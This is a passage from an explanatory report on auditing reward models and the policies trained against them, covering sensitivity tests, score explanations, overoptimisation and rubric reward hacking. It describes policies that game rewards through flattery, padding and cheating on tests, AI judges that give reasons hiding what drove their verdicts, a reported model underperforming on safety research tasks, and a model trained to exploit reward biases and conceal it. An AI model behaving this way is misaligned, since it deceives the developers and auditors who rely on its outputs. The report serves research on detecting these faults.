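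Bharadwaj and colleagues use human preference as the standard. This works well for vagueness in answers to scientific questions, which few people want, but badly for flattery, which their judges chose about half the time and ChatGPT's users seem to have rewarded in April 2025. The standard also depends on which people the developer asks. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly.

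The developer's published principles are a better starting point for judging flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so an auditor could have treated any reward for it as a fault, however popular the sycophantic replies were. People who speak a dialect should have a say in how reward models treat it. Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt is in African American Language. They leave open what a chatbot should do instead and call for work with the communities concerned. Some speakers might want replies in their dialect, while others might find them patronising.

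Whoever decides which biases are legitimate should do so for each type of prompt and before seeing the test results. For example, the developer could allow the model to reward relevant detail in explanations but never to reward repetition. The auditor would then test detail and repetition separately, instead of testing length as a whole. If the developer decided after seeing the results, it could declare any bias legitimate.

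### Finding features nobody listed

A sensitivity test measures only the features its designers thought to include. Even *BiasReducer* (2026), a repair method, starts from seven preset features, including length, formatting and confidence.

Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-token answer. This method needs no list of suspected features, because answers with unexpectedly high scores appear at the top of the ranking. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model ranked forms of "Love" first, while a Llama-based model from the same developer ranked forms of "Freedom" first. But an exhaustive search is practical only for very short answers, so it cannot show whether a model over-rewards, say, a reassuring final paragraph.

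For longer answers, *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to compare higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers and suggest which features explain the difference in score. The paper then checks each suggestion by changing that feature and scoring the answer again. This check is essential because a plausible suggestion may be wrong.

An auditor can also look for score differences that the known features don't explain. After estimating how much length, lists, tone and the other features contribute to the score difference between each pair of answers, the auditor has people read the pairs with the largest unexplained remainder. Best-of-n sampling is a good source of answers for this. If the auditor generates a thousand answers to a prompt and reads the ten with the highest scores, those ten may share an obvious oddity that was too rare to affect the reward model's average accuracy.

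## Explaining why a reward model scored one answer above another

A sensitivity test measures the average effect of one feature over many answers. Lenders, by contrast, tell a refused borrower the few factors that mattered most in that borrower's case. The equivalent explanation for a reward model identifies the few differences between two answers that account for most of the gap between their scores.

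An explanation of why one answer scored above another uses the other answer as its reference. But a text, unlike a credit scorecard, has no rows to swap, so whoever explains the gap must first decide whether to describe the answers by qualities such as politeness, by single words, or by quantities inside the model.

### Editing an answer until the preference flips

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, describe answers by 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, they had GPT-4o identify the relevant words in an answer and rewrite it based on them, making the higher-scoring answer worse or the lower-scoring one better. They then compared the edited answer's score with the score of the other, unedited answer. If the reward model's preference flipped, they counted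 the attribute as strongly relevant, and otherwise as weakly relevant.

Whether the preference flips also depends on how far apart the two scores were. Suppose answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1. A vaguer version of A that scores 1.5 still beats B, but it would have lost if B had scored 2. An auditor should therefore record the change in A's score as well as whether the preference flipped.

Jiang and colleagues tested three small open reward models. For short answers, they found edits that reversed the preference both by worsening the preferred answer and by improving the other one in 69% of pairs about harmful requests and 80% of pairs about helpfulness. For answers of about 800 words, the figure was 33%, probably because one small edit rarely outweighs everything else in a long text. Random rewrites by GPT-4o succeeded much less often, in 22%, 21% and 4% of pairs respectively.

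The method can reveal differences between two reward models that prefer the same answer. In one pair, one answer avoided giving private information about a phone number and the other tried to identify the number's owner. Both models preferred the first answer, so an accuracy test would have scored them the same on this pair. One model changed its preference after edits to the answer's manner, such as its assertiveness. The other changed only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness, so its preference seems to have had more to do with privacy.

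The attributes come from a fixed list, so the method can miss a cause that nobody listed. It also rewrites each answer only once, so its results still include the effect of the rewriter's habitual corrections, which a second rewrite is meant to cancel.

### One pair with three differences

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics cure a cold. Answer B is a correct, short and plain "no". Answer A is a wrong "yes", padded to greater length, with praise for the user's question. The reward model scores A 1.1 points higher. These are invented scores for every mixture of the two answers, measured from B:

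| Version | Plain | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 0 (B) | 0.5 |
| Correct, long | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, short | −2.0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, long | −1.0 | 1.1 (A) |

Length always adds 1.0 point. The effects of flattery and the error depend on each other, because the error lowers a plain answer's score by 2.0 points but a flattering answer's by only 0.4. An auditor can measure a feature's effect by adding the feature to B, by undoing it in A, or by averaging its effect over every order in which the features could be added, as the Shapley method does.

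| Feature of A | Effect when added to B alone | Shapley share | Effect lost when undone in A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Length | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Flattery | +0.5 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| **Sum** | **−0.5** | **+1.1** | **+2.7** |

Flattery adds 0.5 when it comes before the error and 2.1 when it comes after. Each case makes up half of the orders, so flattery's Shapley share is the average, 1.3. Only the Shapley shares add up to A's actual lead.

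Length looks like the main point in A's favour if the auditor starts from B, but flattery does if the auditor starts from A. Removing flattery from A is also the only single change that makes B score higher. No column shows the most useful finding, that flattery removes most of the penalty for being wrong. The auditor can suspect a joint effect whenever the outer columns differ, and should then report the mixtures themselves.

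With three features, the six single edits already produce every mixture, so calculating the Shapley shares requires no more rewriting. With ten features, there would be 20 single edits but 1,022 mixtures, so the auditor could make the single edits first and test combinations only for features whose two effects differ.

### Scores for single tokens

Splitting an answer into tokens avoids choosing features. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) illustrates Shapley values for tokens with the sentence "I like apples". The calculation scores every subset of the words in their original order, such as "I apples", and averages how much each word adds to the score. Three tokens have eight subsets, but 200 tokens have about 10⁶⁰, so anyone using the method on real answers has to approximate the values.

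*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) approximates each token's influence on the score from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the numbers representing that token. The sign of the result shows whether the token raises or lowers the score. The paper uses these influences in training to spread the reward for each reasoning step over its tokens.

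Scores for individual tokens are a poor way to explain why a reward model preferred an answer. Flattery may run through a whole sentence rather than sit in one token. Removing the word "not" can turn a true answer into a false one, so the score assigned to "not" would reflect the answer's correctness. Removing words can also leave fragments such as "I apples", which the reward model may score unreliably. Explanations of credit decisions have a similar problem when they rely on a model's scores for implausible applicants.

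Christian used one-token answers, about 128,000 to 256,000 for each model, which avoids fragments. The reward models tended to score common English words higher. After adjusting for how positive or negative each word was, the effect was still significant in eight of ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, and in two of ten when it asked for the best. Someone comparing two answers would be unlikely to think of word frequency as a reason.

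For longer answers, Christian adapted an algorithm designed to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. It repeatedly swaps tokens to push the reward as high or low as possible. Many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical, and emojis were common. Such a search can expose text the model overvalues, but it does not explain why one ordinary answer scored higher than another.

### Reward models built from named parts

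A developer can also build a reward model whose score is a sum of named parts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) bases the score on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelling every concept for every pair of answers is expensive, so the method requests the labels predicted to be most informative. Jiang and colleagues point out that such sub-scores don't explain why an answer got a high mark for helpfulness.

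Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did without concept labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the difference between two answers is

r(A) − r(B) = Σ wᵢ × (zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B))

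where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. This is the same subtraction as on a scorecard, and it accounts for the whole gap. The joint effects have not gone away, however, since each feature's activity can depend on the whole text.

The version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a strong conventional reward model, so interpretability did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. But an explanation may be long, because with an internal width of 4,096 the model has 65,536 features, and up to 192 are active for any one answer. The four largest may explain only a small part of the gap between two answers' scores.

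The feature names are also less dependable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and then named it. It named one feature "ethical considerations", but that feature responded both to a warning about asking for sensitive information by email and to a stock invitation to ask further questions. If the reward model were rewarding polite endings, this name would hide that proxy.

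Zhang and colleagues tested their control over the model by changing the weight of a feature associated with safety. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, and other scores barely moved. This shows that the feature was active mainly on those answers, but a feature that detected a stock refusal phrase could produce the same result.

Other work has looked for such features in models that were not built from them. *SparseRM* (2025) examined a Gemma model's top ten features for preferring truthful answers and classed four as directly concerned with judging correctness. *SAFER* (2025) identified safety-related features in a reward model and used them to guide both the poisoning and the cleaning of its training data. Interventions like *SAFER*'s are better evidence than a plausible name for a feature, because they test what the feature does.

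### Reasons in writing

Some reward models and AI judges write a critique along with their verdict. Of these explanations, a critique most resembles the notice a lender sends. It may also give respectable reasons that had little to do with the decision.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with false labels. They gave six language models 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and asked for the better one and a brief reason. Each answer carried an invented label, for example that someone wrote it in 2025 or in 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose an answer when it had the favoured label. The average shift was about 18 percentage points for factual explanations and 23 for creative texts, but only 10% and 2% of the written reasons mentioned the labels. These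 are four of the individual results:

| Judge and texts | Labels | Shift in verdicts, in percentage points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, creative | New or old | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, creative | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, factual | New or old | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |

The averages overstate the problem somewhat, because a judge has no need to mention a label that made no difference to a particular pair. But that cannot explain how verdicts shifted by 71 points without a single mention of the label. Gemma's reasons, in the last row, have the opposite fault, because they often mentioned a label that had no overall effect on its verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier experiment with the same design, also found that the labels shifted verdicts but were never mentioned.

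The models used as judges are no longer current. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. A critique written before the verdict can influence it, but may still omit other influences. An auditor can test whether the critique affected the verdict by changing the critique and checking whether the verdict changes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that judge answers give the same reasons as people in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split human reviewers' comments on pairs of answers into separate points, asked 19 models for a fixed number of reasons each, and had another model match the two lists one to one. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points.

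Models with similar accuracy could give very different reasons for their choices. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer that people preferred. The explanation from o3, the larger model, included the fact that the other answer broke the limit. The explanation from o3-mini listed as a strength the preferred answer's heading, which claimed it was under the limit. o3's explanation matched three of the reviewers' four points, and o3-mini's matched none.

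Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to give human-like reasons as well as correct verdicts. These models recovered 37% of the points humans made, compared with 25% for models trained on verdicts alone. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly compares reasons with human feedback, but it also penalizes reasons that match none of that feedback.

If a judge's reasons match those people give, that is useful evidence that it identified the right things, but not that it based its verdict on them. A model rewarded for human-like reasons could learn to write them and still base its verdicts on something else. Omissions are also hard to catch. *Judging the Justification* (2026) planted flaws in written reasons to test an automatic check, and found that removing key issues was harder to detect than inventing evidence or reversing the verdict.

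The same doubt applies to rubric rewards. A judge may award points for "stimulates curiosity" because the answer contains a claim that an expert wrote it. The auditor should therefore add and remove such claims and check which rubric items' scores change.

### Running the credit tests on answers

FinRegLab tested reasons for refusal by changing the named features and by finding similar applicants. *RewardExplainer* includes something close to the first test. For each stated reason, a language model adds the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the first score rises and the second falls. These are the pass rates for one open reward model, FsfairX, on 300 pairs with three reasons each:

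| Source of the reasons | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes, following Jiang and colleagues | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Best trained explainer | 65% | 59% | 48% |

More than half of the best explainer's reasons failed the test in at least one direction. Its lead over GPT-4o also warrants some caution, because its developers had trained it on reasons that passed this kind of test. However, they used a different rewriting model for the final evaluation, so the explainer had not simply learned one rewriter's habits.

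A pass shows that a feature matters, but not how much of the score gap it explains. When a user asked whether a MacBook had three or four legs, the answer that it had none scored 3.6 and the answer that it had four scored −3.1, a gap of 6.7. All three behaviours that the explainer gave as reasons passed. Adding each one separately to the worse answer raised its score by a total of 12.8, while removing each one separately from the better answer lowered its score by a total of 3.3. Adding one of them, clarifying the context, raised the worse answer's score by 5.56, but removing it lowered the better answer's score by only 0.33. The better answer made its point in several ways, so when one was removed, the others probably kept the score high.

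An auditor should use double rewriting for this test and report the share of the score gap that each edit removes. Besides the comparison with correlated features, the auditor needs to test an irrelevant edit of similar size. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a general improvement from rewriting for an effect of the named feature.

Nobody appears to have published a nearest-neighbour test of explanations for a reward model. Such a test would need a large collection of answer pairs already labelled for length, flattery, correctness and other features. Suppose an explanation attributes an answer's higher score to its length and flattery. If the reward model scores the longer, more flattering answer higher in 45 of 50 similar pairs, the explanation is well supported. If it does so in only 27, close to the 25 expected by chance, something else probably determined which answer scored higher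 in the original pair.

*RewardExplainer* reports a related measure, which is how often the stated reasons allow a correct prediction of which answer the reward model preferred. For FsfairX, predictions were correct 92% of the time with the best explainer's reasons and 75% with GPT-4o's. But each prediction is about the same pair of answers that the reasons came from, so the measure does not test whether the reasons hold for similar pairs. Shanklin and colleagues showed that tests of explanations can disagree, so the auditor should also state in advance which test an explanation has to pass.

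### One pair or many

Developers and auditors read these explanations to find faults, and a fault in one pair matters mainly if it recurs. This is a reason to look for patterns across many pairs, as *Reward Auditor* does in its tests of ten kinds of change.

Adding up individual explanations can reveal such patterns. Jiang and colleagues counted how often edits to each attribute flipped a model's preference. On pairs about harmful requests, one of their three models stood out for its sensitivity to harmlessness. It was the only one trained on the dataset those pairs came from, so the count had detected a difference whose cause was already known.

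*RewardExplainer* combined the reasons from 50 pairs of answers into six suspected faults, including a preference for answers that express uncertainty in precise-sounding terms and for answers that repeat the user's own details. Training the reward model further to correct these faults raised its score on a test of such weaknesses from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations.

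Some causes of a score can't be found by examining a single pair of answers. An explanation might accurately attribute a high score for "Freedom" to an emphasis on autonomy without showing where that emphasis came from. Christian and colleagues traced Llama-based reward models' stronger preference for such words to word probabilities in the base Llama model, before any reward training. They could find this only by comparing many words across reward models built on different base models.

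The case for explaining individual scores is that someone has to notice a fault before anyone can count how often it occurs. One pair of answers that Jiang and colleagues examined was about betting on dog fights. An edit meant to make the better answer less appropriate inserted the phrase "the hell", and two reward models raised its score. The researchers then collected 110 pairs to test only whether the model preferred the rude version.

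| Reward model | Parameters | Share of pairs in which it preferred the rude version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 75% |
| DeBERTa, first version | 0.4 billion | 51% |
| DeBERTa, second version | 0.4 billion | 56% |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 30% |
| Skywork | 8 billion | 15% |

With 110 pairs, the two DeBERTa results are too close to 50% to show a preference either way, while the Pythia result shows a clear preference for rudeness. The researchers knew what to test because they had read one edited answer. None of the 15 attributes mentioned swearing, so a table of average effects would have shown only a puzzling result for "appropriateness".

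## What happens when a policy is trained against an audited reward model

An auditor can test a reward model only on answers that already exist. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers it almost never produced before.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers cites an invented expert, and the reward model scores these answers 3 points above all others. An auditor who reads 500 answers has a 39% chance of seeing one. If the developer then generates 1,000 answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will cite an invented expert 63% of the time.

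Reinforcement learning can go further. If training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, the ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this formula as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. If all the other answers have equal scores, it gives these results:

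| Strength of the penalty, β | Answers that cite an invented expert |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 96% |

The reward model is the same in every row, so a developer who audits only the reward model cannot know which row to expect.

### Features that are cheap to increase

A proxy feature with a small weight can also dominate the reward if the policy can easily produce more of it. Suppose a reward model gives 5 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for each reassuring sentence. Ordinary answers contain at most four such sentences, so the model always scores a correct answer above a wrong one. A sensitivity test would detect the effect of reassurance, but the effect would look harmless because each sentence adds only a fiftieth of the value of correctness.

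Now suppose the policy answers 70% of questions correctly.

| Change in the policy | Change in average reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answers rise from 70% to 75% | +0.25 |
| Correct answers rise from 70% to 100% | +1.5 |
| Every answer gains 20 reassuring sentences | +2.0 |
| The same, but correct answers fall to 60% | +1.5 |

The policy may never learn to answer every question correctly, but any language model can write twenty reassuring sentences. In the last row, the policy gains as much reward as it would from answering every question correctly, although its answers have got worse. An auditor therefore needs to measure both the effect of a small change in a feature and how much the score rises when the policy increases that feature as far as it can.

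Borrowers have also found features that are easy to manipulate. An authorised user can use someone else's credit card without being liable for the debt, and the account's history counts towards the user's own credit score. Some people pay to be added to a stranger's well-kept account, a practice called "piggybacking". Someone with three accounts that are 30 months old on average could raise that average to 82.5 months by joining one 20-year-old account, without becoming more likely to repay.

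In *Credit Where None is Due?*, a Federal Reserve study, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain why scoring companies could not ignore these accounts. At the time, Regulation B required lenders to consider the history of accounts on which an applicant's spouse had made the applicant an authorised user. But card issuers generally did not tell the credit bureaus which users were spouses, so the models had to treat all authorised users much alike. In the journal version, Canner, Brevoort and Avery (2013) add that piggybacking may help people get credit they would not otherwise have qualified for.

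According to American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*, Fair Isaac changed its scoring after major lenders complained. A former Fair Isaac manager blamed the card issuers, which could have asked authorised users how they were related to the account holder. The article also warned of consequences for mortgage applicants on a parent's or spouse's card. Fixing a score can hurt people for whom the feature was a fair signal, just as a length penalty can hurt answers that need to be long.

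Piggybacking on other people's credit accounts spreads slowly, because each borrower has to find an account and pay to be added to it. But once training has reinforced a trick, the policy can use it in every answer.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, optimised a policy against each one, and used the gold model to score the results.

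They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score R starts at zero and follows a different curve for each method:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. For best-of-n, α is how fast quality improves at first. In both formulas, β determines how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves further away.

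With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). In the table, the values α = 1 and β = 0.25 are invented, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers generated per prompt, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

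The score from the smaller reward model rises in every row, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may keep earning more reward after the extra length has stopped helping. With larger reward models, β was smaller, so quality fell more slowly. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

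Two of their results complicate the use of KL divergence as a safety limit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method may not be safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

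The experiment also treated the gold model as a perfect substitute for human judgment. Real annotators sometimes choose answers that only look good, and the experiment leaves out that source of error.

### What later work has added

A developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for length did not stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse, much as removing one bias can strengthen another.

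Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They prove, for a simplified model of training, that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. When K is much larger than log M, the data cannot support further gains, and more optimisation only adds risk.

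They tested the rule with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. The best gold score rose with √log M, and the fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Under the rule, 500 times as much data would justify raising K by only log 500, about 6.2. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so the rule still needs testing with reinforcement learning. It also needs testing with human preferences.

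### Whether audit scores predict training results

Early benchmarks were a poor guide to which reward model would produce the best policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark, mostly from people's unpublished prompts. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. A model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-n sampling.

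Benchmark scores were a much rougher guide for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and about 60 after training with reward models whose benchmark scores were anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. But results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, for example if one was built on Meta's finished Llama chat model and the other on a separately trained version of the same base. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

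A reward model can do well with one policy and badly with another, so an auditor has to test it with the policy the developer intends to train.

*Reward Auditor* reports a stronger link from a narrower experiment. The researchers picked five reward models that had done well in their audit of ten kinds of change and five that had done badly. They used each one to train two policies, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and answer styles, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more the policy trained under altered conditions tended to lose to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

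This is good evidence that faults found in an audit carry over into training. But the researchers trained with the same kinds of change they had audited, on questions from the same benchmark, and chose reward models from the two ends of the range. They did not test whether the audit predicts faults it did not cover, or how far a policy can be trained before quality falls.

### Training against rubrics

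Rubrics make the criteria readable, but a policy can still exploit the judge that applies them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies formed a reference panel that played no part in the reward.

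The researchers tracked the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected the criterion.

| | Cheap judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
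| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

An auditor might have accepted a cheap judge that agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. Training then concentrated on the 17% where they disagreed. The score of the policy trained with this judge on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The judges made the same kinds of mistake throughout. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer had not made, or accepted a related topic instead of the specific point. An audit before training could therefore have found the types of error, but not how common they would become.

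The rubrics caused a second problem, which the stronger judge did not solve. The panel preferred the trained policy to the original on 86% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged the answers without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and under 9% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The researchers did not test whether changing that balance would fix the problem.

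In the June study, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known fault in the reward. They gave answers a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and kept a separate score without the bonus. They defined the start of exploitation as the point when the gap between the two scores was growing and the feature was spreading among high-scoring answers.

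The policy exploited the fault in six of eight runs. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 training steps. It is the odds that a good answer contained the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer did. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
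| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that already accompanied good answers tended to spread earlier, because training on quality also reinforced them. Features that spread more slowly still did serious damage. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted fault raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

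A trial run of 300 steps would have caught only three of these six cases. The study used one small policy and artificial faults, so its step counts will not carry over to other systems, but it shows that a short trial can end before problems appear.

### Searching for exploits on purpose

A developer can speed up the search for exploits by training a model to find them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pits two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring answers. The Auditor is a small detector that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

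The detector learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious answers by the Hacker. An answer is suspicious if it outscores the human-preferred one but differs from the rejected answer in an unusual way inside the reward model. The Hacker loses reward when the detector catches it, so it has to find subtler exploits, which the detector then learns to recognise.

This works as a stress test because it searches for the worst cases instead of relying on a sample to include them. Beigi and colleagues also use the detector to adjust rewards during ordinary reinforcement learning. They multiply each reward by the probability the detector gives the answer, raised to a power, usually 2. A score of 3 becomes about 2.4 if the probability is 0.89, and about 0.13 if it is 0.21. The scores must be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

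These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Before training | Ordinary training | With a KL penalty | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34% | 68% | 54% | 43% | 36% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that cheat on their tests | 4% | 57% | 44% | 32% | 18% |

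Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits helped more than the KL penalty did, but much of the problem remained. In a separate experiment, a Hacker was trained only to cheat on programming tests, yet its rate of sycophancy also rose, from 36% to 59%. An auditor who finds one exploit should therefore also look for changes in behaviour that seem unrelated to it.

The detector worked less well in some domains it wasn't trained on. When trained on sycophancy, it detected excessive length fairly well but was only slightly better than chance at detecting cheating in code. It needs access to the reward model's internals and cannot catch faults that come from the human preferences. Once its output affects the reward, the policy optimises against the detector too, so the detector also needs to be audited.

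### Trial optimisation, limits and renewed checks

An audit before reinforcement learning should include trial optimisation with the policy the developer intends to train. The auditor can start with best-of-n, generating sets of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 answers per prompt and taking the answer the reward model scores highest in each set. People then compare these answers without seeing their scores. If they stop preferring the answers from larger sets while the reward keeps rising, that is where overoptimisation begins for best-of-n. The auditor should then read the highest-scoring answers for features nobody had listed.

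Best-of-n can select only answers that the starting policy already writes, so the auditor also needs a small reinforcement learning run. To reach exploits sooner, that run should use either a Hacker or a weaker KL penalty than the real run. If nothing goes wrong, the auditor should report how far the trial went, because the trial gives no assurance beyond that point.

The developer can then cap the KL divergence below the level at which quality fell in the reinforcement learning trial. The cap should apply to each type of prompt as well as to the average, because an average of 1 can mean 1 on every prompt, or 10 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence, so the developer also has to check the policy's outputs.

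Those checks have to continue throughout training, just as banks keep monitoring a model after putting it into use. The auditor should regularly sample new answers, repeat the sensitivity tests on them, and have them judged by people or models that play no part in the reward. Comparing answers over time also matters. In Wang and colleagues' study, monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases of exploitation. An AI agent that compared early and late training logs found all six, with an average error of 20 steps.

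OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16% when the work was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the gap, which grew during reinforcement learning. It may not have come from a reward model, so even a thorough reward audit might have missed it. Running the same paired tasks at intervals could reveal such a gap even if its cause were unknown.

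When a check fails, the developer can collect new judgements of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same across rounds, an assumption they did not test. Each round produces a new reward model, which the auditor has to test before training resumes.

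## An auditing experiment and what an independent validator needs to see

When an audit finds nothing, either the model is sound or the auditors missed the fault. Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a fault and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing tools.

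### How the researchers planted the objective

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training and repeat it on an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The training began with invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to responses that add chocolate to recipes, use needless decimal places, recommend films or remind people to vote. At this stage the model had only been trained on descriptions of the biases.

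The next stage taught the model to act on them. Marks and colleagues did this with example answers and then reinforcement learning. For the replication, the researchers generated several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the relevant biases each one exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers with the highest counts. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model began to exploit those too. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour.

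Finally, the researchers trained the model to resist questioning. This resistance fitted the objective, because one of the invented biases gave a very low score to any answer admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour.

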